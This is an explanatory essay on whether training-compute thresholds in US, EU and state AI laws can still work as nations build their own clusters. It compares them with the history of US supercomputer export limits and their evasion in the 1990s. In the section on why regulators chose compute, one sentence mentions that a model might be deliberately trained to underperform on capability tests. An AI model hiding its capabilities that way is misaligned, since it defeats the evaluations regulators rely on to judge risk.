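# Whether Compute Thresholds for AI Oversight Survive a Proliferation of National Clusters

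## What compute thresholds measure and what would count as failure

A compute threshold is a set number of simple calculations. If training an AI model takes more than that number, the law places duties on the developer, which may include notifying a regulator, publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents. President Joe Biden set the first such threshold for AI in October 2023, in an executive order that his successor has since revoked. The European Union adopted one in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois followed with statutes. In each case, lawmakers use the count as a proxy for how much harm a model could do, which they cannot observe directly.

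### Operations, and operations per second

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. Writers give these totals as powers of ten because they are so large. 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much.

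Training compute is separate from the speed of a chip, or of a cluster of chips that a fast network joins into one machine, which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s is then the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s.

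A government can set a compute threshold for training runs, clusters or chips. A training-run threshold is set in total FLOP and applies to a particular model. A cluster threshold is set in FLOP/s and applies to a facility, whatever its owner does with it. Biden's order also required reporting of clusters above a certain capacity, and Heim and Koessler point out that such a cluster may only run finished models for users. A chip threshold also uses speed, and it suits export control, where officials inspect goods at the border. US limits on AI chips since 2022 work this way, while the older limits on supercomputers applied to whole machines.

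Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and a training run gets 40% of that because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Each chip then performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs roughly 2.9 million chip-days, which is 32,000 chips working for 90 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth as many chips, about 3,200, over the same period.

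The 32,000 chips have a combined peak of 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s whether they are used to train one large model, train forty small ones or answer customers' questions. The smaller cluster of 3,200 chips could also reach 10^26 FLOP, in two and a half years. The total also depends on the assumption that the chips sustain 40% of their peak. An outsider can only guess at this figure, because runs at different percentages look the same from outside the building. Over 90 days, the larger cluster would perform 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 30%, below a threshold of 10^26, and 1.2 × 10^26 at 50%, above it.

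The developer can avoid that guess by counting operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. Which stages of training to count is less settled. Most of the computation happens in pre-training, the long first run on a broad data set, and smaller rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning follow. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute, and at about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They also argue that other companies often fine-tune a model many times, so each new version would need a new measurement. The EU act and all three state laws, however, include the later rounds.

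### Why regulators chose training compute

The strongest practical reason to use compute thresholds is that a company can tell before training starts whether a run will cross one. A run on tens of thousands of chips has to be budgeted for, so the company works out the total compute beforehand. A model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. By then thieves may already have had a chance to steal it, which is why Heim and Koessler want strong cybersecurity in place while a large run is still under way. Pistillo and colleagues observe that testing has other weaknesses: evaluators have no standard method, showing that a capability exists is far easier than showing that one is absent, and a developer might deliberately train a model to underperform.

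Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves small developers alone. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million in 2024 and one of 10^25 about $7 million. They assumed a rent of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a price they called optimistic, and left out salaries and failed experiments. At the same rent, the 2.9 million chip-days above would cost more, about $125 million, because that example assumes that chips do less useful work per hour. At either cost, few universities or start-ups would cross 10^26 by accident. This protection weakens over time, though, because the computation that a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years.

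The third reason, that compute has tracked capability, is more open to dispute. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to bring better performance on real tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if people misuse it or if it pursues the wrong goals. Heim and Koessler describe this as a chain of three imperfect correlations and conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

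Training compute does not always track a model's capabilities or the danger it poses. Capabilities do not rise as smoothly as loss falls. Pistillo and colleagues cite early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and then improved sharply, though some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Fine-tuning and better prompting can add as much capability as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute, for a small fraction of the cost. A smaller model can also match a larger one if it uses more compute when answering a question. Some dangerous systems are small. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, to find toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents.

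In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) traces compute thresholds to an old dispute in computer science over whether bigger is always better. She doubts that compute is a good proxy for risk and that any fixed threshold will stay relevant. Heim and Koessler accept much of this, but reply that a developer who avoids a threshold by cutting compute while keeping the same algorithms gets a weaker model. Better algorithms do reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but Heim and Koessler expect this effect to be gradual. The disagreement is partly about how fast this happens, which can be measured, and partly about how much to expect of a threshold.

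### The threshold as a first filter

Supporters give compute thresholds a fairly limited role. In Heim and Koessler's scheme, a threshold is an initial filter that picks out a small group of models for capability tests and risk assessments, which then determine what safety measures the developer must take. Heim and Koessler add that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties based on it should be. Crossing 10^26 FLOP might oblige a company to notify the government and test its model, but should not by itself settle whether the company may release it.

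Other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and goes further only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a platform with 44 million may be just as harmful.

A compute threshold can wrongly include a harmless model and give its developer some unnecessary paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because crossing the threshold triggers official scrutiny and the model may otherwise get none. Pistillo and colleagues therefore treat a way of updating the threshold as part of its design, and suggest setting it somewhat below the level that causes concern, as a safety margin.

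Politicians have not always accepted the filter argument. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which covered models above 10^26 operations if the compute cost more than $100 million. According to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, Newsom questioned whether regulation should be based on cost and computation when officials could evaluate a system's actual risks. Transformer answered that thresholds are the best available way to limit the burden of regulation, since the alternative is to evaluate everybody. A year later Newsom signed a lighter law that also used the 10^26 figure.

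### The lines in law

| Law | Line on training compute | Other criteria | Status | How the line can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Issued 30 October 2023; revoked January 2025 | Secretary of Commerce could update it |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Commission can designate models below the line | In force since August 2024 | Commission can amend it by delegated act |
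| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Signed 29 September 2025; in effect since 1 January 2026 | Yearly recommendations to the legislature, the first due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Same revenue test | Signed December 2025, amended 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Yearly report with any recommended updates, from 2028 |
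| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Same revenue test | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with safety-framework and audit duties from 2028 | Yearly report with any recommended updates, from 2029 |

The EU AI Act treats compute as evidence of a model's capability, while the American state statutes use it to define which models they cover. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the act is concerned with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model has them once training passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission can also reach the same conclusion about a smaller model on other grounds. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier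 model as one trained on broad data, for general use, with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The law does not cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however capable it may be.

The wording of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is nearly identical to California's on this point. New York matched California deliberately. Its original bill also used compute to decide which developers counted as large, but an amendment replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. New York now applies a compute threshold to the model and a revenue threshold to the company. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, a first among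 the states according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

The tenfold gap between the EU and state thresholds affects how many models are covered. Rijo cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and says that far fewer were above 10^26.

### National clusters and the question they raise

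A national cluster is a large AI computing facility that a state owns, funds or controls for national purposes, and "sovereign compute" is the policy of building them. The case for thresholds based on training compute was developed for a different situation, in which a handful of rich companies buy or rent chips from a few suppliers, under governments that want to supervise them. Pistillo and colleagues, for instance, think monitoring would be simpler because a few cloud companies dominate the market and already record chip-hours to bill their customers. A ministry that trains a model on its own machines has no customer to bill, so it lacks that reason to record chip-hours.

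The question is whether a fixed FLOP threshold can still serve as a first filter when many states own such clusters, better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, and developers can train one model across several sites. These changes could weaken a threshold in different ways. More efficient algorithms might make a law cover the wrong models even if regulators can still enforce it, while state ownership might leave regulators with a well-chosen threshold and no one to apply it to. The nearest precedent is the US limits on supercomputer exports, which Washington raised repeatedly as ordinary computers caught up.

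### Four tests

A threshold passes the sorting test if most models above it warrant concern and those below it do not. It fails if so many ordinary commercial models exceed it that regulators cannot give any of them proper attention, and it fails more seriously if models below it match the dangerous abilities of those above. One hazardous biology model trained with very little compute would not show failure, because the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations are meant for general-purpose models. A general-purpose model trained with well under 10^25 operations that matched last year's best would be much stronger evidence.

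Detection requires that someone other than the developer can find out that a training run has crossed the threshold, preferably before the run ends. Self-reporting works for companies that fear penalties and publicity, and cloud providers' records can back it up. Under California's statute, when the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must favour ones that outside parties can verify, that are simple to apply and that tell a developer early whether it is covered. The threshold fails this test if a developer can cross it on its own hardware, or by splitting the run across several sites, without leaving a trace that a regulator could realistically follow.

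The reach test is whether the law applies to whoever trains the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together set a de facto national standard, since no leading developer will stay out of all three. That is plausible for companies with customers. But the New York and Illinois acts define the "person" who can be a frontier developer as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body, so the definition excludes a government that trains its own model, even if everyone knows the model exists.

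Updating is the last test, and the hardest to judge in advance, because the threshold may need to rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they let a smaller run produce a model that once needed a larger one. Falling prices, or evidence that models at the current level are safe, are reasons to raise it. The threshold passes if an official body has the power to change it and does so before it stops being useful. Heim and Koessler report that training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010. If that rate held, the largest runs would grow about 32-fold between the signing of the Illinois act in July 2026 and January 2029, when the state's emergency management agency must deliver its first report on whether the law needs changing.

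## How supercomputer export limits were set and raised

Between 1992 and 2002 the US government raised its limit on supercomputer exports from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials applied the limit to each machine a company wanted to export. They wanted to keep fast computers out of foreign weapons programmes, where engineers could use them to simulate nuclear explosions, design submarines and process radar signals. Presidents could change the limit and did so seven times between 1993 and January 2002. Judged only by whether the limit was updated, the system looks successful, although the later changes mostly followed forecasts of what computer makers were about to sell.

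### The first definitions

Western governments had restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc since 1949 through the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, a Paris-based group whose members could veto one another's exports. Supercomputers became an export question in the mid-1970s, when the American company Cray Research began to sell them, as Johnston recounts in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998). Japanese companies learned to build comparable machines in the early 1980s. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries, including non-communist ones that CoCom did not cover. They used informal guidelines and discussed particular sales, which Johnston judges was effective until the mid to late 1980s. The machines were large, few and dependent on long support from the manufacturer, so a buyer would have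 struggled to obtain one secretly or to run it alone.

Manufacturers asked for a numerical definition of a supercomputer because smaller computers were approaching supercomputer speed, and they hoped a fixed threshold would stop the Defense Department from interfering with ordinary sales. In a 1988 trade act, Congress set the threshold at 160 million floating-point operations per second. Two years later the Commerce Department replaced it with three thresholds, 100, 150 and 300 million, depending on the destination country.

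Limits in MTOPS began soon afterwards. In 1992 the Commerce Department defined a high-performance computer as one above 195 MTOPS and required a licence to export it, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report. Computers available outside the CoCom countries were far slower, reaching at most 26 MTOPS by CoCom's May 1991 estimate. Such comparisons concern foreign availability, which is whether a buyer could get an equivalent machine from suppliers outside the controls.

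American workstations, the powerful desktop computers used by engineers, had reached 195 MTOPS by 1993. The new Clinton administration raised the supercomputer definition to 2,000 MTOPS that autumn, then lowered it to 1,500 in February 1994. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Japan protested against Washington's unilateral decision and would not go above 1,500, while Johnston credits lobbying by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Both may have contributed. This was the only time in the MTOPS period that officials lowered the general figure.

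CoCom dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is a voluntary group in which governments agree on lists of sensitive goods but each decides its own exports. The United States could still agree on a common limit with its partners, but it could no longer veto their sales.

### The country tiers of 1996

President Clinton announced a wider reform in October 1995, and the Commerce Department put it into effect in January 1996. It sorted countries into four tiers, an approach US officials took up again for AI chips in 2025. Companies could sell any computer to tier 1, which included Western Europe, Canada, Mexico, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. Sales to tier 2, which covered South America, South Korea, South Africa, much of South-East Asia and several central European countries, needed a licence only above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq, Libya and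 North Korea, could in practice buy nothing.

The difficult cases were the 50 countries in tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Exports to these countries needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian ones. A 5,000 MTOPS machine could therefore go to a Russian weather office without a licence but not to a Russian weapons laboratory. The exporter had to work out whether a buyer was military or civilian, and Johnston points out that the reform in effect moved this judgement away from the government.

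### The diversions of 1997

That arrangement's weakness became public within about a year. In February 1997 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, announced that his ministry had bought several computers from the American company Silicon Graphics for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Press reports put their speed at about 4,500 MTOPS, well above the threshold for military buyers, and the company had no licence. Its chief executive said that Russian officials had described the purpose as environmental science, but the laboratory's website showed that it worked on nuclear explosives. Gary Milhollin, a campaigner against the spread of nuclear weapons, told Congress that the government would probably not have known of the sale if Mikhailov had not boasted about it.

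A second Russian laboratory, Arzamas-16 in the closed city of Sarov, reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules, after the United States had refused several exports for nuclear work. The United States at first demanded the computers back, but after two years of negotiation Russia agreed instead to move them to a new commercial computing centre in Sarov, which opened in October 1999.

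A US government review reportedly found a Sun Microsystems computer at the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a weapons research institute run by the Chinese army. One of Sun's Hong Kong distributors had allegedly sold it in 1997 without a licence, and it went back to the United States that November. According to Johnston, other buyers bought computers rated at about 1,900 MTOPS, just under the limit, and added circuit boards that took them well over it.

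These cases suggest the limits did poorly on the detection test, but they can't show how common evasion was, because they include only the evasion that was discovered. The Chelyabinsk sale became known because the buyer revealed it. Upgrades caused a related problem, since an official could measure a machine correctly at the border and still not know how fast it would be a month later.

### Notification and checks under the 1998 defence act

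Congress responded with the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which Clinton signed on 18 November 1997 despite objections from his own officials. Johnston, writing within months of the vote, names the revelations of 1997 as the cause. McLoughlin and Fergusson present the act partly as an answer to the Cox report on the transfer of American technology to China. That can't be right, because the House created the committee behind the report in 1998, and the committee published it in May 1999.

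The act kept the tier 3 licence thresholds at 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS but required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, even to a civilian buyer. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The act thus made the government responsible again for judging who the customer was, at least for computers fast enough to require notice.

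From November 1997 to August 1999 the government approved 4,092 high-performance computers for tier 3 countries, including 1,924 for China, according to *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Only 141 of the 4,092, or 3.4%, required a licence.

The act also ordered the Commerce Department to check every such computer after delivery, whether or not it had needed a licence. *Export Controls* (Johnson 2000), a GAO official's testimony to a Senate committee, reported that by September 1999 officials had completed only 104 checks, about 27% of those required for exports from fiscal year 1998. Two-thirds of the unchecked machines were in China, which had accepted no visits before an arrangement made in June 1998. Under that arrangement, China treated American requests for checks as non-binding and insisted that one of its own ministries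 carry them out. American officials could attend only by invitation, and no check could take place more than six months after the computer arrived.

In January 2002 Michael Garcia, the Commerce official responsible for export enforcement, testified that about 700 checks were outstanding. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) attributes the backlog to China's control of the inspection schedule. Garcia added that some of the computers awaiting inspection were no longer fast enough to be controlled. The limit had risen above their speed while the checks were pending.

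Even a completed check mainly established where a computer was. Johnson reported that Energy Department officials thought an owner could easily hide how it used the machine. An inspector could find out by examining the computer's internal data, but that was costly and intrusive and required specialists. Regulators would face a similar difficulty in determining whether a foreign cluster has trained a large model.

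### The rises, and what each figure meant

The tier 3 licence limits did not change for three and a half years, then rose five times in two and a half years. President Clinton made the first four increases between July 1999 and January 2001. With the last of these, he merged tier 2 into tier 1, after tier 2's limit had risen from 10,000 to 20,000, 33,000 and then 45,000 MTOPS. He said then that he would prefer to end the computer controls altogether because no meaningful standard remained, but that the 1998 act required him to keep them. President George W. Bush made the fifth increase in January 2002.

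As the table shows, the figures measured different things, though accounts of these years often present them as comparable.

| Date | MTOPS | Which line the figure was |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Definition of a high-performance computer; exports above it needed a licence |
| Autumn 1993 | 2,000 | New US definition |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Definition after the cut |
| January 1996 | 2,000 and 7,000 | Tier 3 licence lines for military and civilian buyers |
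| November 1997 | 2,000 | Tier 3 notification level for all buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 and 12,300 | Tier 3 licence lines for military and civilian buyers; 6,500 also became the notification level in January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 and 20,000 | Tier 3 licence lines for military and civilian buyers; 12,500 also became the notification level in August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Single tier 3 licence line for all buyers; notification level due to follow in February 2001 |
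| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 licence line |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 licence line, in force from 3 March 2002 |

The increase from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS over ten years is 974-fold, or about one doubling a year, but it compares a general definition with a limit for one group of countries. The civilian limit for tier 3 allows a closer comparison. It rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in six years, doubling about every 15 months, and all of that growth came after July 1999. The military limit rose 95-fold over the same six years.

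Had the limits not been raised, rules that once applied to a few special machines would have covered ordinary office computers within about a decade. Most new desktop machines in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, which was 30 to 60 times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1992. All of them would have exceeded the 1996 limit for military buyers, and many would have exceeded the civilian limit too. The Commerce Department would have had to license office equipment or ignore its own rule.

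The AI thresholds will not age in quite this way, because a faster chip does not by itself exceed a limit on training compute. But the compute used in training runs has grown faster than the MTOPS limit did. Heim and Koessler report that it grows fourfold a year, or two doublings.

### How officials chose a new figure

Under the 1998 act, the President had to send Congress a report before raising the tier 3 notification level. The report had to cover the extent to which other countries could supply computers between the old and new levels, every potential military use of such machines, and the effect of those uses on national security. The new level could take effect only six months after the report. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

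The licence line for civilian buyers could change at once, but the military line and the notification level could rise only after Congress had six months to review the change. On 1 February 2000 Clinton raised the civilian line to 20,000 MTOPS. The other two rose to 12,500 MTOPS on 14 August. On 30 August he announced a single licence line of 28,000 MTOPS, replacing the military line that had just taken effect.

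The new figures came from manufacturers' forecasts. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), companies expected a 6,100 MTOPS processor that autumn and a widely sold eight-processor computer running at 26,000 MTOPS early in 2001. The administration set the limit slightly above that computer's speed, at 28,000 MTOPS, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) put the limit into Commerce Department rules that October.

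The July 1999 limits fit the same pattern even more closely. Manufacturers told GAO that computers using a forthcoming Pentium processor from Intel, the largest chip maker, would reach 6,250 MTOPS with four processors and 12,251 with eight. The new military limit was 6,500 MTOPS and the civilian limit was 12,300, each just above the corresponding figure.

Officials had a reason to consider future machines when setting limits. Richard Lehman, who led a business group that lobbied for trade, had told Congress in 1993 that a company could prove foreign availability only after it had lost customers to foreign competitors. On that view, a limit based on current sales would always come too late. Johnson objected that the executive branch was relying on what companies said they would make next, with no sales to confirm it. The law did not define "widely available" or "uncontrollable", so auditors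 could not test whether a machine met either description.

The forecast used to justify the 2002 increase was inaccurate. The Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group, asked for a higher limit in August 2001. In December, the President reported to Congress that servers containing 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would approach 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available early in 2002, and named ten companies expected to produce them. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) changed the rules in March. When GAO contacted the ten companies, it found that only Unisys was producing such a server in May 2002. Others had no plans to, partly because they lacked software and customers.

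The old limit had not been blocking much trade either. Commerce received 16 licence applications in 2001 for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one, so officials had raised the limit to accommodate a very small market. The United States also acted without the other Wassenaar members, whose limit was still 28,000 MTOPS.

Military danger played a smaller part in the choice of limits. In July 1999 the President reported that computers of every speed had significant military uses, and that no limit could separate harmless machines from militarily useful ones. So the government set the new limits according to what it believed it could control. Defense officials told GAO much the same about the 190,000 MTOPS limit. Design work on the Joint Strike Fighter, an American combat aircraft, had used machines of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, and from January 2000 the Russian or Chinese military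 could buy such a machine without a licence. By 2002 computers at or below the 190,000 MTOPS limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs.

Officials succeeded in updating the limit to keep it above ordinary commercial computers, as a workable rule requires. The main weakness was that each increase gave them less reason to think the machines below the limit were safe. An AI threshold revised only to exempt the next generation of commercial models could have the same problem, even if every revision came on time.

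### Adjusted Peak Performance

By the early 2000s officials doubted the unit of measurement, MTOPS, as well as the limit itself. A review by several departments concluded that MTOPS no longer served national security, according to *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the new name of the Commerce Department's export office. The old formula included operations on short numbers, which cheap chips had become very good at for handling sound and video. This could overstate a machine's value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. The formula also gave similar ratings to computers built from ordinary processors and to vector machines, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. The government considered vector machines much more valuable for weapons work.

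The Wassenaar members agreed on a replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), in December 2005, and the United States adopted it on 24 April 2006. APP counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. The calculation multiplies each processor's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other kind. The sum of these results is the machine's rating in weighted teraflops (WT).

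The new limit was 0.75 WT. A computer with ordinary processors reached it at a peak of 2.5 trillion operations per second, because 2.5 × 0.3 is 0.75. A vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion. Because of the weights, an ordinary computer could be three times as fast as a vector one before it needed a licence.

The change of unit also raised the limit, though the two scales do not convert exactly. A Commerce Department table, *License Exceptions TSR and APP Levels*, lists the old levels for computer software and technology, 75,000 and 190,000 MTOPS, beside the new ones, 0.04 and 0.1 WT. Both pairs give about 1.9 million MTOPS per weighted teraflop. At that rate, 0.75 WT would be roughly 1.4 million MTOPS, more than seven times the 2002 limit. The bureau said it intended to free slower machines, and noted that Chinese groups had already built faster systems by linking ordinary computers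 together.

Wassenaar members still relied partly on forecasts, setting the basic control level for computer technology and software at 0.04 weighted teraflops (WT) after chip makers projected what they would be producing by the end of 2007. One expected chip, a dual-core Itanium, would rate 0.0384 WT, just under that level.

Officials in 2006 regarded operations on short numbers as a distortion, and APP leaves them out. Nobody then had much reason to consider how this would affect the measurement of AI chips. Developers now train AI models mainly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so APP ignores most of the work that an AI chip does. US limits on AI chips use other measures.

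The government has raised the APP limit at least four times since then. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised it in 2011, following a Wassenaar decision of December 2009, and again in July 2012, according to its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012). Another increase followed in September 2016, in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). The most recent of the four, from 29 to 70 WT, took effect on 14 March 2023.

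The limit has risen more slowly than it did in the MTOPS years. It grew 93-fold between 2006 and 2023, doubling about every two and a half years. The Wassenaar members take time to agree on a new limit, and the United States takes more time to write it into its own rules. The members agreed on 70 WT in December 2021, fifteen months before American exporters could use it. The 1998 act also still required the Commerce Secretary to send Congress a report and wait 60 days.

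The limit rose in 2023 for much the same reasons as two decades earlier. Servers with 32 processor sockets were approaching the 29 WT limit and would probably pass it with the newest chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). Banks, hospitals and other businesses wanted more of these servers. Wassenaar members chose 70 WT to allow a few years of growth before the next adjustment. The bureau expected no change in the number of licence applications, because the new limit only kept pace with the machines on sale.

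## What investigators found about why the supercomputer limits failed

While officials were raising the computer limits, two groups examined whether the limits worked. Stanford University researchers, commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments, tried to work out the range in which a limit could be useful. GAO's auditors then looked for the evidence behind the officials' figures. Both groups thought new technology was weakening the controls, but they disagreed about whether anyone had shown that the government could no longer control the machines it was releasing.

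### The range in which a limit can work

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) argues that a computer export limit makes sense only if three conditions hold. Some important military problem must require a powerful computer. A country that worries the United States must have the scientists and industry to use one. And the computers must have features that let governments control where they go. The first two conditions give a reason for the limit, and the third makes it enforceable.

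These conditions give any limit a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that governments cannot realistically control or that countries of concern already have. A limit below it only burdens sellers, because buyers can get the machines anyway. The upper bound is the speed needed for the least demanding military use above the lower bound. A limit higher than that lets buyers get computers fast enough for that use. If the lower bound rises past the speed needed for every important military use, no sensible limit remains.

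The researchers found the lower bound by asking how hard a machine was to track. Small, cheap computers that dealers sell by the thousand are harder to track than large ones that the maker installs, and computers that owners can upgrade are harder still. In 1994 a Silicon Graphics server cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen, and a buyer could start with the small version and add processors without the maker's help. The researchers judged that such a model became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale, once a second-hand market had formed.

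The investigators based the upper bound on interviews and Defense Department records of about 700 computing projects. In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. A group of military research uses began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield uses, including defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore have met all three conditions.

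Because both bounds were moving, Goodman and colleagues recommended recalculating them at least once a year. They expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would put it above both groups of military uses. The speed needed for a given military calculation tended to fall, because better algorithms and software reached the same result in fewer operations. But engineers would invent more demanding uses as faster machines arrived, and these could keep the upper bound above the lower one.

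The government did not do that. The civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS that it adopted in January 1996 was consistent with the study, but the government kept it until July 1999. By the researchers' forecast, uncontrollable computers had passed that limit about two years earlier. The military limit of 2,000 MTOPS was below the study's lower bound from the start, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it.

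Goodman and Wolcott returned to the question with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), which concluded that the controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Fast computers had many military uses, but it was becoming difficult to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue successfully, and that needed a computer governments could still control.

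The numbers in the 1995 study are less reliable than its framework. Most project records listed the computers engineers were using or wanted, which could be much faster than the work required. The researchers had about three months, so they could ask about minimum needs in only a small fraction of cases.

### Why the Cold War controls held

Goodman and colleagues thought computer controls had worked during the Cold War, when CoCom's members ran them together. They called that policy "effective beyond reasonable expectations" because they knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer. The Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, the most powerful Soviet machine to go into series production, needed ten processors to reach 94 million operations per second, while the American Cray-1 from the previous decade had a peak of 160 million.

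The Soviet lag had other causes, especially a weak domestic chip industry. A count of known smuggling cases also leaves out any that stayed secret. Still, the three conditions clearly held better then, when the computers were few and large and the main adversaries were a few scientifically advanced states. A numerical limit can work under those circumstances, so the later trouble does not show that such limits always fail.

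Even effective controls could give a state a reason to develop its own supply, as they did in India. In 1986 India installed an American Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, under safeguards that kept its scientists from using it. High prices and export conditions then pushed Indian institutes to build their own machines from commercially available chips. In 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, which had 64 processors and a peak speed of 1.5 billion operations per second, and they later installed Param computers in Russia, Germany, Canada and elsewhere.

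### Mass-market chips and the dispute over availability

The Stanford researchers blamed the shrinking range mainly on commercial microprocessors. A new processor cost billions of dollars to develop and manufacture, and only personal computers and workstations sold in large enough numbers to pay for it, so makers of large machines began using the same chips. Workstation companies put many processors into one cabinet, and the speed of these computers grew about a hundredfold in three years. Computers sold to banks and engineering firms had reached speeds that officials still treated as strategic.

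GAO accepted this account of the technology in September 1998 but rejected the conclusion that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable. The researchers had said that tracking the machines would cost more than government and industry would tolerate, but they had not estimated the cost. Their criteria were also vague. For example, the number of machines at which tracking becomes difficult could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand.

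GAO's auditors then looked for foreign availability, which under US law meant an unrestricted foreign supply large enough and good enough to defeat the controls. In a companion report that month, GAO found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad. Of the three Japanese companies that competed worldwide, two reported no sales to tier 3 countries, and the third gave figures only by region. One German company had made a few sales to tier 3 countries. No American manufacturer reported losing a sale in a tier 3 country to a foreign competitor.

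China, India and Russia could not easily replace restricted imports with computers of their own. American officials believed that China's computers ran at about 2,500 MTOPS, although China had announced a 13,000 MTOPS model, and that India's ran at about 2,000. An Energy Department official said that Russia had never built one faster than 2,000. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries had no unrestricted foreign source of computers above 2,000 MTOPS.

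The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a Cold War concept and that the test should be whether buyers could find a machine anywhere in a global market, including one made in America. GAO pointed out that in March of that year, Commerce had told Congress to set controls above the level of foreign availability.

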